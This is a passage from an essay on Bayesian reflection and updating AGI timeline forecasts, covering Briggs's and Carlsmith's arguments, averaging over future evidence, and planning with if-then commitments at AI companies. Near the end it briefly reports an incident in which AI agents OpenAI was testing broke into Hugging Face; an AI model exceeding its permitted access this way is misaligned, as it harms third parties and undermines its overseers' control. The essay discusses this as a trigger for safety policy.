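Taken literally, the principle is sometimes terrible advice. Briggs collects counterexamples, including an imaginary drug called LSQ that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows they will take LSQ tomorrow can predict that belief but has no reason to adopt it today. Likewise, the woman who will forget her spaghetti dinner has no reason to become less sure of it now. Van Fraassen (1995) remarked that his critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew he would lose his judgment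 when he heard the sirens.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, gives a more ordinary example. People with a phobia of flying may know that they will think a crash is much more likely once they are on the plane. They shouldn't raise their estimate while they are at home, because boarding tells them nothing new about the plane's safety.

Briggs requires Reflection only of people who are certain that they will update by Bayes' rule and that whatever they take to be evidence will be true. LSQ violates the first condition if it distorts people's reasoning and the second if it makes them see things that didn't happen. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, similarly describes van Fraassen's principle as about learning, or about belief changes that are improvements.

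Hardly anyone can be certain of both conditions, so Briggs also gives a version with a correction:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D.

Here D is the amount by which you expect r to exceed what your evidence will support. Suppose Persi, a magician, is about to tell you how a coin landed. You are 90% sure he knows, and if he doesn't, he will guess. He is so persuasive that you will be certain he is right either way. If he says heads, the chance that the coin landed heads is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95%. So if you learn today that you will end up certain of heads, you should now be 95% confident of heads, and D is 5 percentage points.

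An AGI forecaster can make the same correction. If they expect to say 50% for AGI by 2032 on the evening of a model launch, and think excitement will account for 8 of those points, they should count it as 42%. Past launches can help them estimate D if they recorded their views on the day and again after using the model for a month. If excitement and disappointment are equally likely to distort a particular number, and by the same amount, then D is zero and they can use that number without correction.

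One of Briggs's examples resembles the situation of many AGI forecasters. A scientist at a small-town university has what looks like strong evidence for a groundbreaking discovery, but knows that most such scientists rightly come to doubt their discoveries within three months. Briggs argues that the scientist should become less confident now, before the contrary evidence arrives, provided the scientist expects that evidence to be true and not misleading. By the same reasoning, if most people who study AI for a year come to expect AGI sooner, and for good reasons, someone about to start studying it should already expect AGI somewhat sooner.

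It can be hard to tell in advance whether the reasons for a change in belief will be good. Briggs imagines an agnostic considering enrolling at William James University, where all the professors believe that people can choose their beliefs. The agnostic expects to leave 90% confident that God exists. The university might ruin their standards of evidence, teach them to notice evidence they had been missing, or do both. Taking a job at an AI company raises the same question. A new employee may see unreleased models, but will also have lunch every day with people who expect AGI soon. If they expect the job to raise their probability of AGI soon from 30% to 50%, and think half of that change will come from what they learn about the models, they should move to 40% before they start.

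Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a Dutch book like the one against forecasters whose later credences don't average out to their present one. Briggs replies that this Dutch book reveals self-doubt rather than incoherence. It is incoherent to believe both a claim and its opposite, but someone who suspects themselves of doing so may just be realistic. *Diachronic Dutch Books* argues that Briggs's test for telling self-doubt from incoherence is too strict, since it classifies some cases of self-doubt as incoherence. Whichever side is right about the test, a forecaster who expects hype to sway them shouldn't adopt the swayed opinion in advance.

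### Carlsmith's 5%

In a 2021 report, Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems with the wrong goals, and a 65% chance that someone would build sufficiently advanced AI systems by then. Such a catastrophe requires those systems to exist, so the two estimates imply that its probability would be about 8% (5% divided by 65%) once they did. Carlsmith was in effect predicting that when he saw machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92% sure that there would be no such catastrophe.

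Soon after publishing the report, he realised that he expected to be very scared instead. If he thought he would put the risk at 20% when the systems arrived, for example, his estimate should have been 0.65 × 20%, or 13%, from the beginning. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate. Before that, he should have given at most a 50% chance that his estimate would ever double, and he isn't sure that he saw enough new evidence to explain the change.

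He attributes this to having accepted the arguments about AI without quite believing that they described the real world. He expected language models to improve quickly, and they did, but he was still shaken when he used the latest ones. He was similarly affected by a 2023 experiment in which 25 AI characters in a simulated town organised a Valentine's Day party. It made him feel that people might be living in a simulation themselves. But a friend had told him months before that simulations would soon contain all sorts of intelligent agents, and he hadn't doubted it, so he learned almost nothing from the experiment that he didn't already expect.

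He compares this to young men who go off to war. Beforehand, they might have said that the trenches would be horrible and that some of their friends would die. They would have been right, but they still weren't prepared for it. Katja Grace similarly says that calling AI risk abstract is like calling the Second World War abstract in 1935, when the war was abstract only in people's minds and would be concrete when it came.

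This kind of mistake can survive a check for consistency. Carlsmith imagines a forecaster who is 80% sure that a future model will be "scary smart". Asked today, they say that such a model would lead them to put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, and that otherwise they would say 10%. The average is 18%, so if they report 18%, their numbers are consistent. But if they actually saw the model, they would say 50%. With that number the average is

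0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

The forecaster's arithmetic was fine. They had guessed their later credence from a distance, in the same detached mood that produced their present one.

The frightened later self might be wrong, as with the flying phobia. Carlsmith says that deciding which self to trust is a judgment call, but he gives two reasons for usually siding with the later one: it will have seen much more of what happened, and some things are hard to grasp until you are close to them. For example, he would trust a soldier to understand what a casualty is, even though a journalist may have the right casualty figures.

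The first reason is stronger. The second explains why a later self might understand the situation better, but Carlsmith acknowledges that being close to something can also distort people's judgment, in either direction. People get used to new technology quickly, and someone who once thought that an AI able to pass a coding interview would be alarming may hardly react when it happens, because the rest of their life feels the same. Sometimes that calm is justified, since machines that beat people at chess turned out to show less than many had expected. Carlsmith insists that a later self who is less worried deserves the same hearing as one who is more worried.

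### From risks to dates

Carlsmith was writing about how dangerous AI will be, but his check also works for AGI timelines. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that AI will be able to do a programmer's whole job by 2028, gives a 15% chance of AGI by 2032, and thinks AGI by 2032 is impossible unless that happens first. These estimates imply that if such an AI exists in 2028, the chance of AGI by 2032 is about 21%. The forecaster should imagine having watched that AI do the job for a few months, and ask whether they would still be 79% sure that AGI was more than four years away.

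The forecaster may decide they would be. Programming might be unusually easy to automate, and they may have already considered that. But if they know they would say 50%, their current estimate should be at least 35%.

Using a model probably gives you better evidence about when AGI will arrive than about how dangerous it will be. Use shows you fairly directly what AI can do, but the danger depends largely on the behavior of much more powerful systems. Impressions from the first hour are less reliable, because a model can talk fluently and still fail at jobs that take a week. It is therefore more useful to ask what you will believe after a month of using the model than what you will believe just after watching its launch.

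People also change their timelines for reasons other than a failure of imagination. One of Carlsmith's readers recalled an argument from around 2018, when OpenAI estimated that the computation used to train the largest models was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a training run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025. Spending couldn't keep growing that fast, so it seemed that progress would soon slow sharply if AGI hadn't arrived by then. The doubling time turned out to be more like six to ten months, and developers got more out of each unit of computation than early research had suggested. Someone who shortened their timeline after finding this out was responding to new information, which they couldn't have obtained in 2018 by imagining the future more vividly.

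### Averaging over the next results

A forecaster can check for a predictable change in their credence by listing the main results they might see next, how likely each one is, and what credence they would hold after seeing it. They then compare the average of those later credences, weighted by likelihood, with their present credence. The later credences should be the ones they would endorse once any excitement had worn off.

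Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2032 a 25% chance and is waiting for the next major model. The third column below contains their first guesses.

| Next model | Probability | Later credence, first guess | Later credence, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly above trend | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| About on trend | 60% | 30% | 27% |
| Clearly below trend | 20% | 20% | 9% |
| Average | | 32% | 28% |

The first guesses average

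0.2 × 50% + 0.6 × 30% + 0.2 × 20% = 32%,

which is 7 points above the forecaster's present credence. To find out which of the numbers is wrong, they can ask how likely each result would be if AGI were coming by 2032 and if it weren't.

They decide that a model clearly below trend would be about four times as likely if AGI weren't coming by then as if it were, so such a model should lower their credence to below 10%, not to 20%. They also decide that an on-trend model is about equally likely either way, so it should hardly change their credence. They still think a model clearly above trend would raise their credence to 50%.

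Each later credence depends on the present one, so the forecaster has to revise them together. The last column gives a set of numbers that fits all three judgments and averages 28%, so the forecaster should raise the present credence by 3 points. The other 4 points of the mismatch came from giving too little weight to a disappointing model and too much to an ordinary one.

A forecaster who trusted the first guesses more than the original 25% should move to 32% instead. Either way, they can compare the table with what they do when the model comes out.

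The list should also leave room for results that the forecaster hasn't thought of. Suppose they give a 10% chance that the most important development will be something not in the table. They can't say what credence they would have after it, but if they have no reason to think it would point one way, they can enter their present 28%, which leaves the average unchanged. If such surprises have usually made AGI look closer, they might enter 40%, and the average becomes

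0.9 × 28% + 0.1 × 40% = 29.2%.

A vague feeling that something unexpected will probably shorten timelines doesn't justify a large change to the forecast unless the forecaster thinks such surprises are very likely or would be enormous.

### Should you "just update all the way"?

People whose credence in a claim has been rising for years sometimes hear that they should "just update all the way", as AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy put it in a tweet. Carlsmith worries that readers might take this literally. For example, someone who has watched a candidate climb in the polls might raise their credence that the candidate will win from 95% to 100% to avoid another predictable rise, and so become certain of something they have good reason to doubt.

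Tailcalled, in *Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, objects that a rare large fall may balance a steady rise, as it did for the forecaster waiting for four releases. The post gives the example of someone who thinks that either AI will cause an apocalypse or someone will first find a way to make AI safe, which could happen at any time. Suppose they give each outcome a 50% chance and think a solution would be equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten years. After one year without a solution, they should put the chance of an apocalypse at 52.6%, and after five years at 66.7%. Going to 100% after five years would ignore the one-in-three chance that a solution will still arrive.

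Tailcalled agrees that some people should update all the way, such as those who thought a specific obstacle would keep AI from becoming dangerous and then saw AI overcome it. Suppose a forecaster thought language models had a 30% chance of learning advanced mathematics by 2025, and that AGI by 2035 would be 50% likely if they did and impossible if they didn't. The forecaster therefore gave AGI by 2035 a 15% chance. Once models have learned advanced mathematics, the forecaster should go straight to 50%. A forecaster who goes to 20% and then to 25%, looking for a new obstacle each time, is updating too slowly.

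A commenter on the post described a mixture of these cases. Their median for AGI had moved from about 2050 to somewhere between 2030 and 2035. They had first relied on Metaculus and AI researchers, then formed their own view. They had also given a 30% chance that language models would stop improving with size, but GPT-2 and GPT-3 continued the improvement. That evidence alone could raise their probability of AGI by a given year by a factor of at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4. Then Minerva, the language model that broke the record on the MATH benchmark, removed what they called their last "trip wire". If that was the last obstacle they believed in, they should have made a large change to their forecast at once.

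Another commenter made what may be the best objection to the slogan. A steady trend that doesn't come from a deadline or a run of new evidence probably does mean that something is wrong, but the person may have moved too far already, perhaps by counting the same evidence several times. For example, they may hear one person after another announce that they now believe a claim, without finding out why. Each announcement deserves some weight, but if they all rest on the same evidence, it is easy to give them too much weight in total. In that case the person should move back, and going to the end of the trend would make the mistake worse.

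The error can be large. Suppose a forecaster at 20% for AGI by 2032 reads that five well-known people have shortened their timelines, and treats each change as evidence favouring AGI by 2032 by 1.5 to 1. If the five had separate evidence, the forecaster's credence should rise to about 65%. If all five were reacting to one report, and their agreement about how to read it adds nothing, it should rise only to about 27%. A forecaster who noticed only that their credence had risen five times in a row might conclude that it should be 80%.

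This is a danger for AGI forecasters, who read each other's work and respond to the same few releases. To check for it, they can go back to their credence before the run began, list the separate pieces of evidence they have seen since, and count each one once. The resulting credence may be higher or lower than their current one. Tailcalled also warns against telling other people to update all the way, since people rarely publish the whole model behind their opinion, and few others read it in full when they do.

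### Changing your mind by thinking

Forecasters also change their dates after thinking longer about old evidence. The usual proof of conservation of expected evidence doesn't cover this, because it assumes a person who has already worked out everything that follows from what they know. But a similar rule seems reasonable. Before working out a distant digit of pi, you might give a 10% chance that it is a 7. The calculation will move you to 100% or 0%, but the average credence you expect to end up with is still 10%.

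*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proved a version of this for an idealised reasoner that keeps thinking for ever. (Benson-Tilsen is the critic of confident short timelines who debated Demski.) The reasoner's credences work like the ticket prices in a Dutch book argument, with imaginary traders in place of the bookmaker. It must set these prices so that no trader with a workable strategy can make unlimited profits from a limited stake. If the reasoner could foresee that its price for some kind of claim would rise with more thought, a trader could profit by buying now and selling later. Under the paper's theorem of "no expected net update", the gap between the reasoner's present credence and its expected later credence shrinks to zero in the long run.

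The theorem holds only in the long run, which is a serious limitation. The reasoner's beliefs can be ridiculous on any particular day. Someone could set all of them to zero on day 23, and the reasoner would still be a logical inductor. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee to a human forecaster who spends an afternoon on a timelines model.

A reasoner's current credence can equal its expected later credence even if its later opinions don't deserve trust. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes a reasoner that gives a claim 50% and expects to learn whether it is true, but also expects to react insanely, by going to zero if the claim is true and to 100% if it is false. Its expected later credence is 50%, but it would be better off believing the opposite of whatever it ends up thinking. A separate theorem shows that logical inductors come to trust themselves.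 Roughly, if a logical inductor learns that its later credence in a claim will be above some level, it gives the claim at least that probability now. However, it can't know its later credence too precisely, because a claim about that credence could then create a paradox.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) states a similar requirement for arguments. It asks that a procedure that estimates a quantity from a set of arguments be unable to predict its own error or how further arguments will change its estimate. A forecaster about to read a long case for short timelines can apply the same standard. If they expect the case to persuade them, they should ask whether it would be as persuasive if it were wrong. If it would, its author is like Persi. If it wouldn't, they have some reason to shorten their timeline before reading it.

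Greenblatt's estimates tend to change when he thinks about them more, but they can meet this standard as long as he doesn't expect the changes to move them earlier or later on average. A forecaster who has reflected five times and moved to an earlier date each time should suspect that further reflection would tend to do the same, though five is a small number and the reflections may have covered the same considerations.

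Nobody can list every idea they might have later, because writing down a new idea means already having it. In 2020 Cotra couldn't have put "I will realise that automating AI research is enough" in a table, since she would have realised it as she wrote it. Briggs's proof assumes that a person can list all the evidence they might receive, so it doesn't cover such cases. A forecaster can still guess how often new ideas will change their mind and by how much, but they can't average over particular ideas they haven't had yet.

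### When the old number was just wrong

Someone who takes these rules seriously may be tempted to use them to protect an old estimate. Carlsmith imagines a sceptic who once gave a tiny probability to an AI catastrophe, has since seen some alarming demonstrations, and now feels the probability is about 20%. The sceptic remembers that, under their old estimate, they were almost certain never to go that high, and wonders whether to choose a lower number.

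Carlsmith thinks this puts too much weight on the old number. It may have been far too low, and the person probably never worked out a careful distribution over what they might think later. He imagines someone who has to estimate the probability that the next US president will be a potato. They say one in 10⁵⁰, and a moment later change it to one in 10⁴⁰. The questioner objects that a good Bayesian would have been almost certain never to make such a large change. But the person was making up a very small number under pressure, and had no earlier considered opinion that the new number could contradict.

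The old probability deserves a second look, since the person may have known something then that they have since forgotten. If they find nothing, they should say "oops" and use the new one. Carlsmith suspects that people are more often held back from doing this by embarrassment, concern for their status, and loyalty to people who share their old view than by loyalty to the old probabilities themselves. He would like others to stop making fun of people who change their minds.

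## How should plans allow for a forecast that may change?

A forecaster can work out what to believe today by averaging over the possible next results. How much those results could vary also matters when the forecaster is making plans, because they can wait for the news and then act on it.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AGI will come early, by the end of 2036. They can start a preparation that costs 10 units and is worth 50 if AGI comes early and nothing if it comes late. Starting now is worth

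0.3 × 50 − 10 = 5.

A release due soon will move their credence to either 50% or 10%, and they think each is equally likely. At 10% the preparation would be worth 0.1 × 50 − 10 = −5, so they would drop it. At 50% they would go ahead, but they would be starting late, and only a share f of the benefit would survive the delay. Waiting is therefore worth

0.5 × (0.5 × 50f − 10) = 12.5f − 5

when that is positive. If f is below 0.4, they wouldn't start even after a strong release, and waiting is worth nothing. Waiting beats starting now only if 12.5f − 5 is more than 5, which requires f to be above 0.8.

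By waiting, the forecaster avoids a loss of 5 in the half of cases where the release disappoints, so the information is worth 2.5 on average. If the delay reduces the benefit by more than a fifth, the forecaster loses more by waiting than the information is worth.

How much a forecaster loses by waiting for new evidence depends mainly on how long the work takes. Moving savings or switching a small team to another project takes weeks, so a forecaster can usually wait for the next release and lose very little. Training researchers, passing a law or protecting a company's models from theft can take years, and a late start may leave the work unfinished when it is needed. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, applies this to AI development. He thinks we should probably slow down now, until we have the security and governance that would let people slow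 down or stop later.

Sometimes the forecaster can split the job. If spending 2 units now keeps the whole benefit available, they can hold the other 8 until after the release. Splitting the job is worth −2 + 0.5 × (25 − 8) = 6.5, which is better than starting everything now, and better than waiting unless f is above 0.92.

### How far might the forecast move?

The release was worth waiting for only because it might lower the forecaster's credence below 20%, where the preparation is no longer worth doing. If it could move the forecaster only to 40% or 20%, neither result would give them a reason to cancel, and waiting would be no better than starting now.

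*Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* estimates that people have already spent at least dozens of person-years on timeline research. The post accepts that timelines could affect whether to seek influence soon or build skills for later, and which research and policies to pursue. But a more precise date helps only if it would change one of those choices.

Forecasters need some idea of how much their credence should normally move to judge whether it could cross a threshold by a given date. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa imagines someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 50% chance and whose credence then moves up or down one point at a time until it reaches 0% or 100%. This takes 2,500 steps on average, which follows from the equality behind the test for excess movement, since the starting uncertainty is 0.25 and each step adds 0.0001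 of movement. If the evidence arrived evenly over ten years, the person's credence would move by a point four or five times a week. Kwa expects fewer changes in practice because large events account for much of the movement, but he thinks an ideal forecast would move by a point in perhaps half of all weeks.

The calculation also works in reverse. If a share s of the present uncertainty will disappear by some date, on average, the standard deviation of the credence at that date is

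√(s × p(1 − p)).

For the forecaster at 30%, the uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), is 0.21. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, the first year removes a tenth of that on average, and the standard deviation of the change in the forecast is about 14 points for the year and about 2 points for a single week. A release that will move the forecast to either 50% or 10% removes an average of 0.04 of the 0.21, which is nearly two years' worth of evidence at that pace. Anyone who expects to learn that much from one release should be able to say what it will reveal.

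Several commenters objected that beliefs about AI don't follow a random walk. LawrenceC described someone who gives a catastrophe a 50% chance over the next ten years and expects no warning. Their estimate would usually move by only about a tenth of a point a week. He also pointed out that going from 50% to certainty either way takes an average of 2,500 one-point steps, but only 25 ten-point steps. Averages can also mislead, he noted, because someone at 99% needs 99 one-point steps on average to reach certainty, but half the time needs only one.

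Kwa replied that the random walk isn't essential. Share prices move in bursts too, and the American stock market still often moves 1% in a week, though it moves 10% only a couple of times a decade. The two eventually agreed that frequent small changes are consistent with rationality under reasonable assumptions, and that the no-warning model almost never fits a well-informed forecaster. They advised against aiming for a change every week, since fixating on individual news articles is a poor way to forecast.

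The objection about shape matters most for planning. The formula for the standard deviation holds whether evidence arrives gradually or in bursts, but the same standard deviation can lead to different decisions. If a 30% forecast is equally likely to move to 40% or 20%, the standard deviation is 10 points and waiting is never the better choice. If the forecast instead has a 90% chance of rising to 33.3% and a 10% chance of falling to zero, the standard deviation is still 10 points, but waiting is better if more than about 93% of the benefit remains after the delay.

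The timing of the evidence also matters. Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that the uncertainty about when AI will transform the world probably won't be resolved until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will be left. If he's right, s is small for the next few years and waiting will teach people little that they can use.

### Planning for more than one date

A forecaster who planned only for their median date would make the wrong choice in the example. At 30%, their median is later than 2036, so they would assume that AGI comes late and skip a preparation worth 5. They would start preparing only when their credence passed 50%, although the preparation is worthwhile at anything above 20%.

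Ord uses Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 to show the risk of planning for a single period. The forecast implied a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. The next term is the most likely, but a plan that fits only that term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong. Ord also warns officials against picking whichever credible date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

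Slow projects can still be worthwhile. Ord thinks a book needs about five years to have a real impact, and he gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within that time. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He used to think there was no time to write another book, but now believes he gave that argument too much weight. If the chance rose to 50%, the book would keep half its value, and would still be worth more than a quick project with less than half the book's full value. But he also notes that direct work on AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, so an hour of it may achieve more today.

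Ord's median is 2038, but he told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he couldn't rule out nine months. Someone with such a wide forecast needs a mixture of projects, including some that would produce results within a year or two. Ord suspects that governments do too little to prepare for early AI, and that people who already work on AI risk may do too little work that would produce results late.

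After METR's November 2026 report, Zvi Mowshowitz said a good plan mustn't depend on having more time than 2027 allows, and needs a fallback in case the crucial events don't happen that year. He added that small differences in how fast AI progress accelerates can change the date a lot.

*Enough about AI timelines* recommends choosing work that makes sense on almost any timeline, such as campaigning for a pause in AI development. It argues that people who change strategy whenever a new model comes out should already have allowed for stronger models. That criticism is fair for plans that depend on the current trend continuing. But even campaigners for a pause have to decide whether to concentrate on this government or the next, which depends on when they expect AGI to arrive.

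### Deciding in advance

A conditional plan specifies a result, a date by which to check for it, and what to do if it happens. For example, a charity might decide that if any model can do a week of its researchers' work by June 2027, it will move half its staff to short projects within a month. The charity then doesn't have to choose its response during the excitement of a launch, and nobody has to defend the change against accusations of a sudden loss of nerve. The plan should also include what the charity will do if no model can do this by then.

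The trigger has to come early enough for the response to work. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months and a safeguard takes a year to build, that length will double three times before the safeguard is ready. A company that needs the safeguard when models can do 40-hour tasks should start building it when they can do five-hour tasks.

AI companies have adopted plans of this kind, known as if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes "tripwire capabilities", abilities dangerous enough that reaching them should trigger strong and possibly costly precautions. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) presents such policies as a way for companies to make sure security keeps up with their models' capabilities.

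Anthropic's experience shows how hard it can be to tell whether a result has occurred. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. In August 2026, Anthropic said it didn't believe it had reached the threshold. METR's November estimate was roughly double the old rate, which would put Anthropic at the threshold, but the estimate's range extended well to either side. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thought from her own reading that Anthropic had already crossed it.

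The answer also depends on what one measures. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, while staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. A commitment worded only as "twice as fast" leaves room for argument about which measure counts.

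A plan also needs someone to decide whether its trigger has been met. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse to show much. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that METR thought the public version of the August report understated the acceleration. After METR's findings, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised that within weeks the company would give its own account of where it stood (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). A company that judges whether its own trigger has been met has an interest in finding that it hasn't. It would be better to name an outside judge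 beforehand, and to agree that the precautions begin if the evidence is too uncertain to settle the question.

Looser plans avoid some of these disputes. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* gives an imaginary AI developer called Magma a playbook to adapt as new information comes in. The playbook isn't meant to be enforceable, so although it can help a well-intentioned company think ahead, it can't make a reluctant one comply.

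Individuals have made conditional plans too. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks the median date for superintelligence could be in early 2028 if nobody slows AI down. He recommends pressing AI companies and the state of California for a pause, or at least much slower development, within 6 to 12 months. He also recommends lobbying Congress or the president for a slowdown or a pause if, within six months, there is an incident about ten times as severe as the one in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. This conditional plan has a triggering event, a deadline and an action, though people could easily disagree about what counts as ten times as severe. Someone would also need to draft the proposal and meet the right officials before the incident, because that work is slow.

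Jurkovic's earlier post, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, which assumed a median of 2027, advised readers to plan year by year and to think through several possible futures, so that when things change they can recognise one they have already considered and be less likely to panic. In November 2026 he added a note that his median was back to around the end of 2027. A reader who had thrown away their three-year plan when forecasts lengthened would have had to write it again with much less time left.

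People can plan for an early AGI date without thinking it the most likely one. *What's the short timeline plan?*, by a member of Apollo Research, argued that AI able to replace a top researcher could plausibly exist by 2027, and raised the concern that so few detailed plans for that case were public.

### The costs of acting too early

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, written in mid-2025, proposes a trigger in the opposite direction. It says that people who worry about AI catastrophe should pause and reconsider their focus on doom if the situation still feels basically the same in January 2028. The post compares this to a stop-loss order, which automatically sells a share if its price falls too far.

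The post mainly argues that fear leads to burnout. Frightening people makes sense when the danger is immediate, as in a house fire, but not when it unfolds over decades, because nobody can stay in a state of emergency that long. The post also says that fear has led some people to deceive others and treat them as unimportant. These are one person's impressions of one community, but the point about exhaustion is plausible. Jurkovic, who expected AGI much sooner, likewise warned readers not to start working far longer hours, since they would need to be in good shape when events sped up.

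The first commenter to reply rightly objected that 2028 was a bad test, because most people they knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period. Even Kokotajlo, in his early 2026 forecast, gave only a 27% chance that AI would match top experts by the date he considered most likely, in 2028. If that date passes without such an AI, the evidence favours the view of a sceptic who was certain there would be none by then over Kokotajlo's by only 1.37 to 1 (1/0.73). Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should raise their probability for the sceptic's to only 58%. A useful trigger is a result that is much more likely under one view than the other.

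People who plan for an early date can also lose credibility. Ord says that once a named year arrives, most people feel entitled to complain that the event hasn't happened, even if the forecaster meant the year as a median. He expects some of these complaints in 2027 because of the scenario *AI 2027*. Those who want to be heard in the 2030s should therefore give a range and avoid warnings that will look foolish if AGI comes late.

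The danger is greater when many people in a community change their plans at once. After METR's report, some prominent figures spoke of disaster within months, but Mother Jones found that even most people who fear AI takeover thought such extreme risks were more likely a few years away. If Naam is right about the gap between benchmarks and real work, people who abandoned slower projects for a six-month campaign may find that they still had time to finish them.

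Early work can also become obsolete. Ord points out that today's kind of language model didn't exist nine years before he wrote, and that governments, technology and the leading companies could be different in another nine. Research on the quirks of one current model, or a campaign built around one politician, may be worth little by then.

Some early actions would do harm if AGI came late. Ord's example is the American restrictions on chip exports to China, which might slow China down for a few years but could put it ahead by 2035 by pushing it to build its own industry. In the example at the start, the preparation was worth nothing if AGI came late. If it would instead do 8 units of damage, starting now is worth

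0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 8 − 10 = −0.6,

and the forecaster should leave it alone unless their credence rises.
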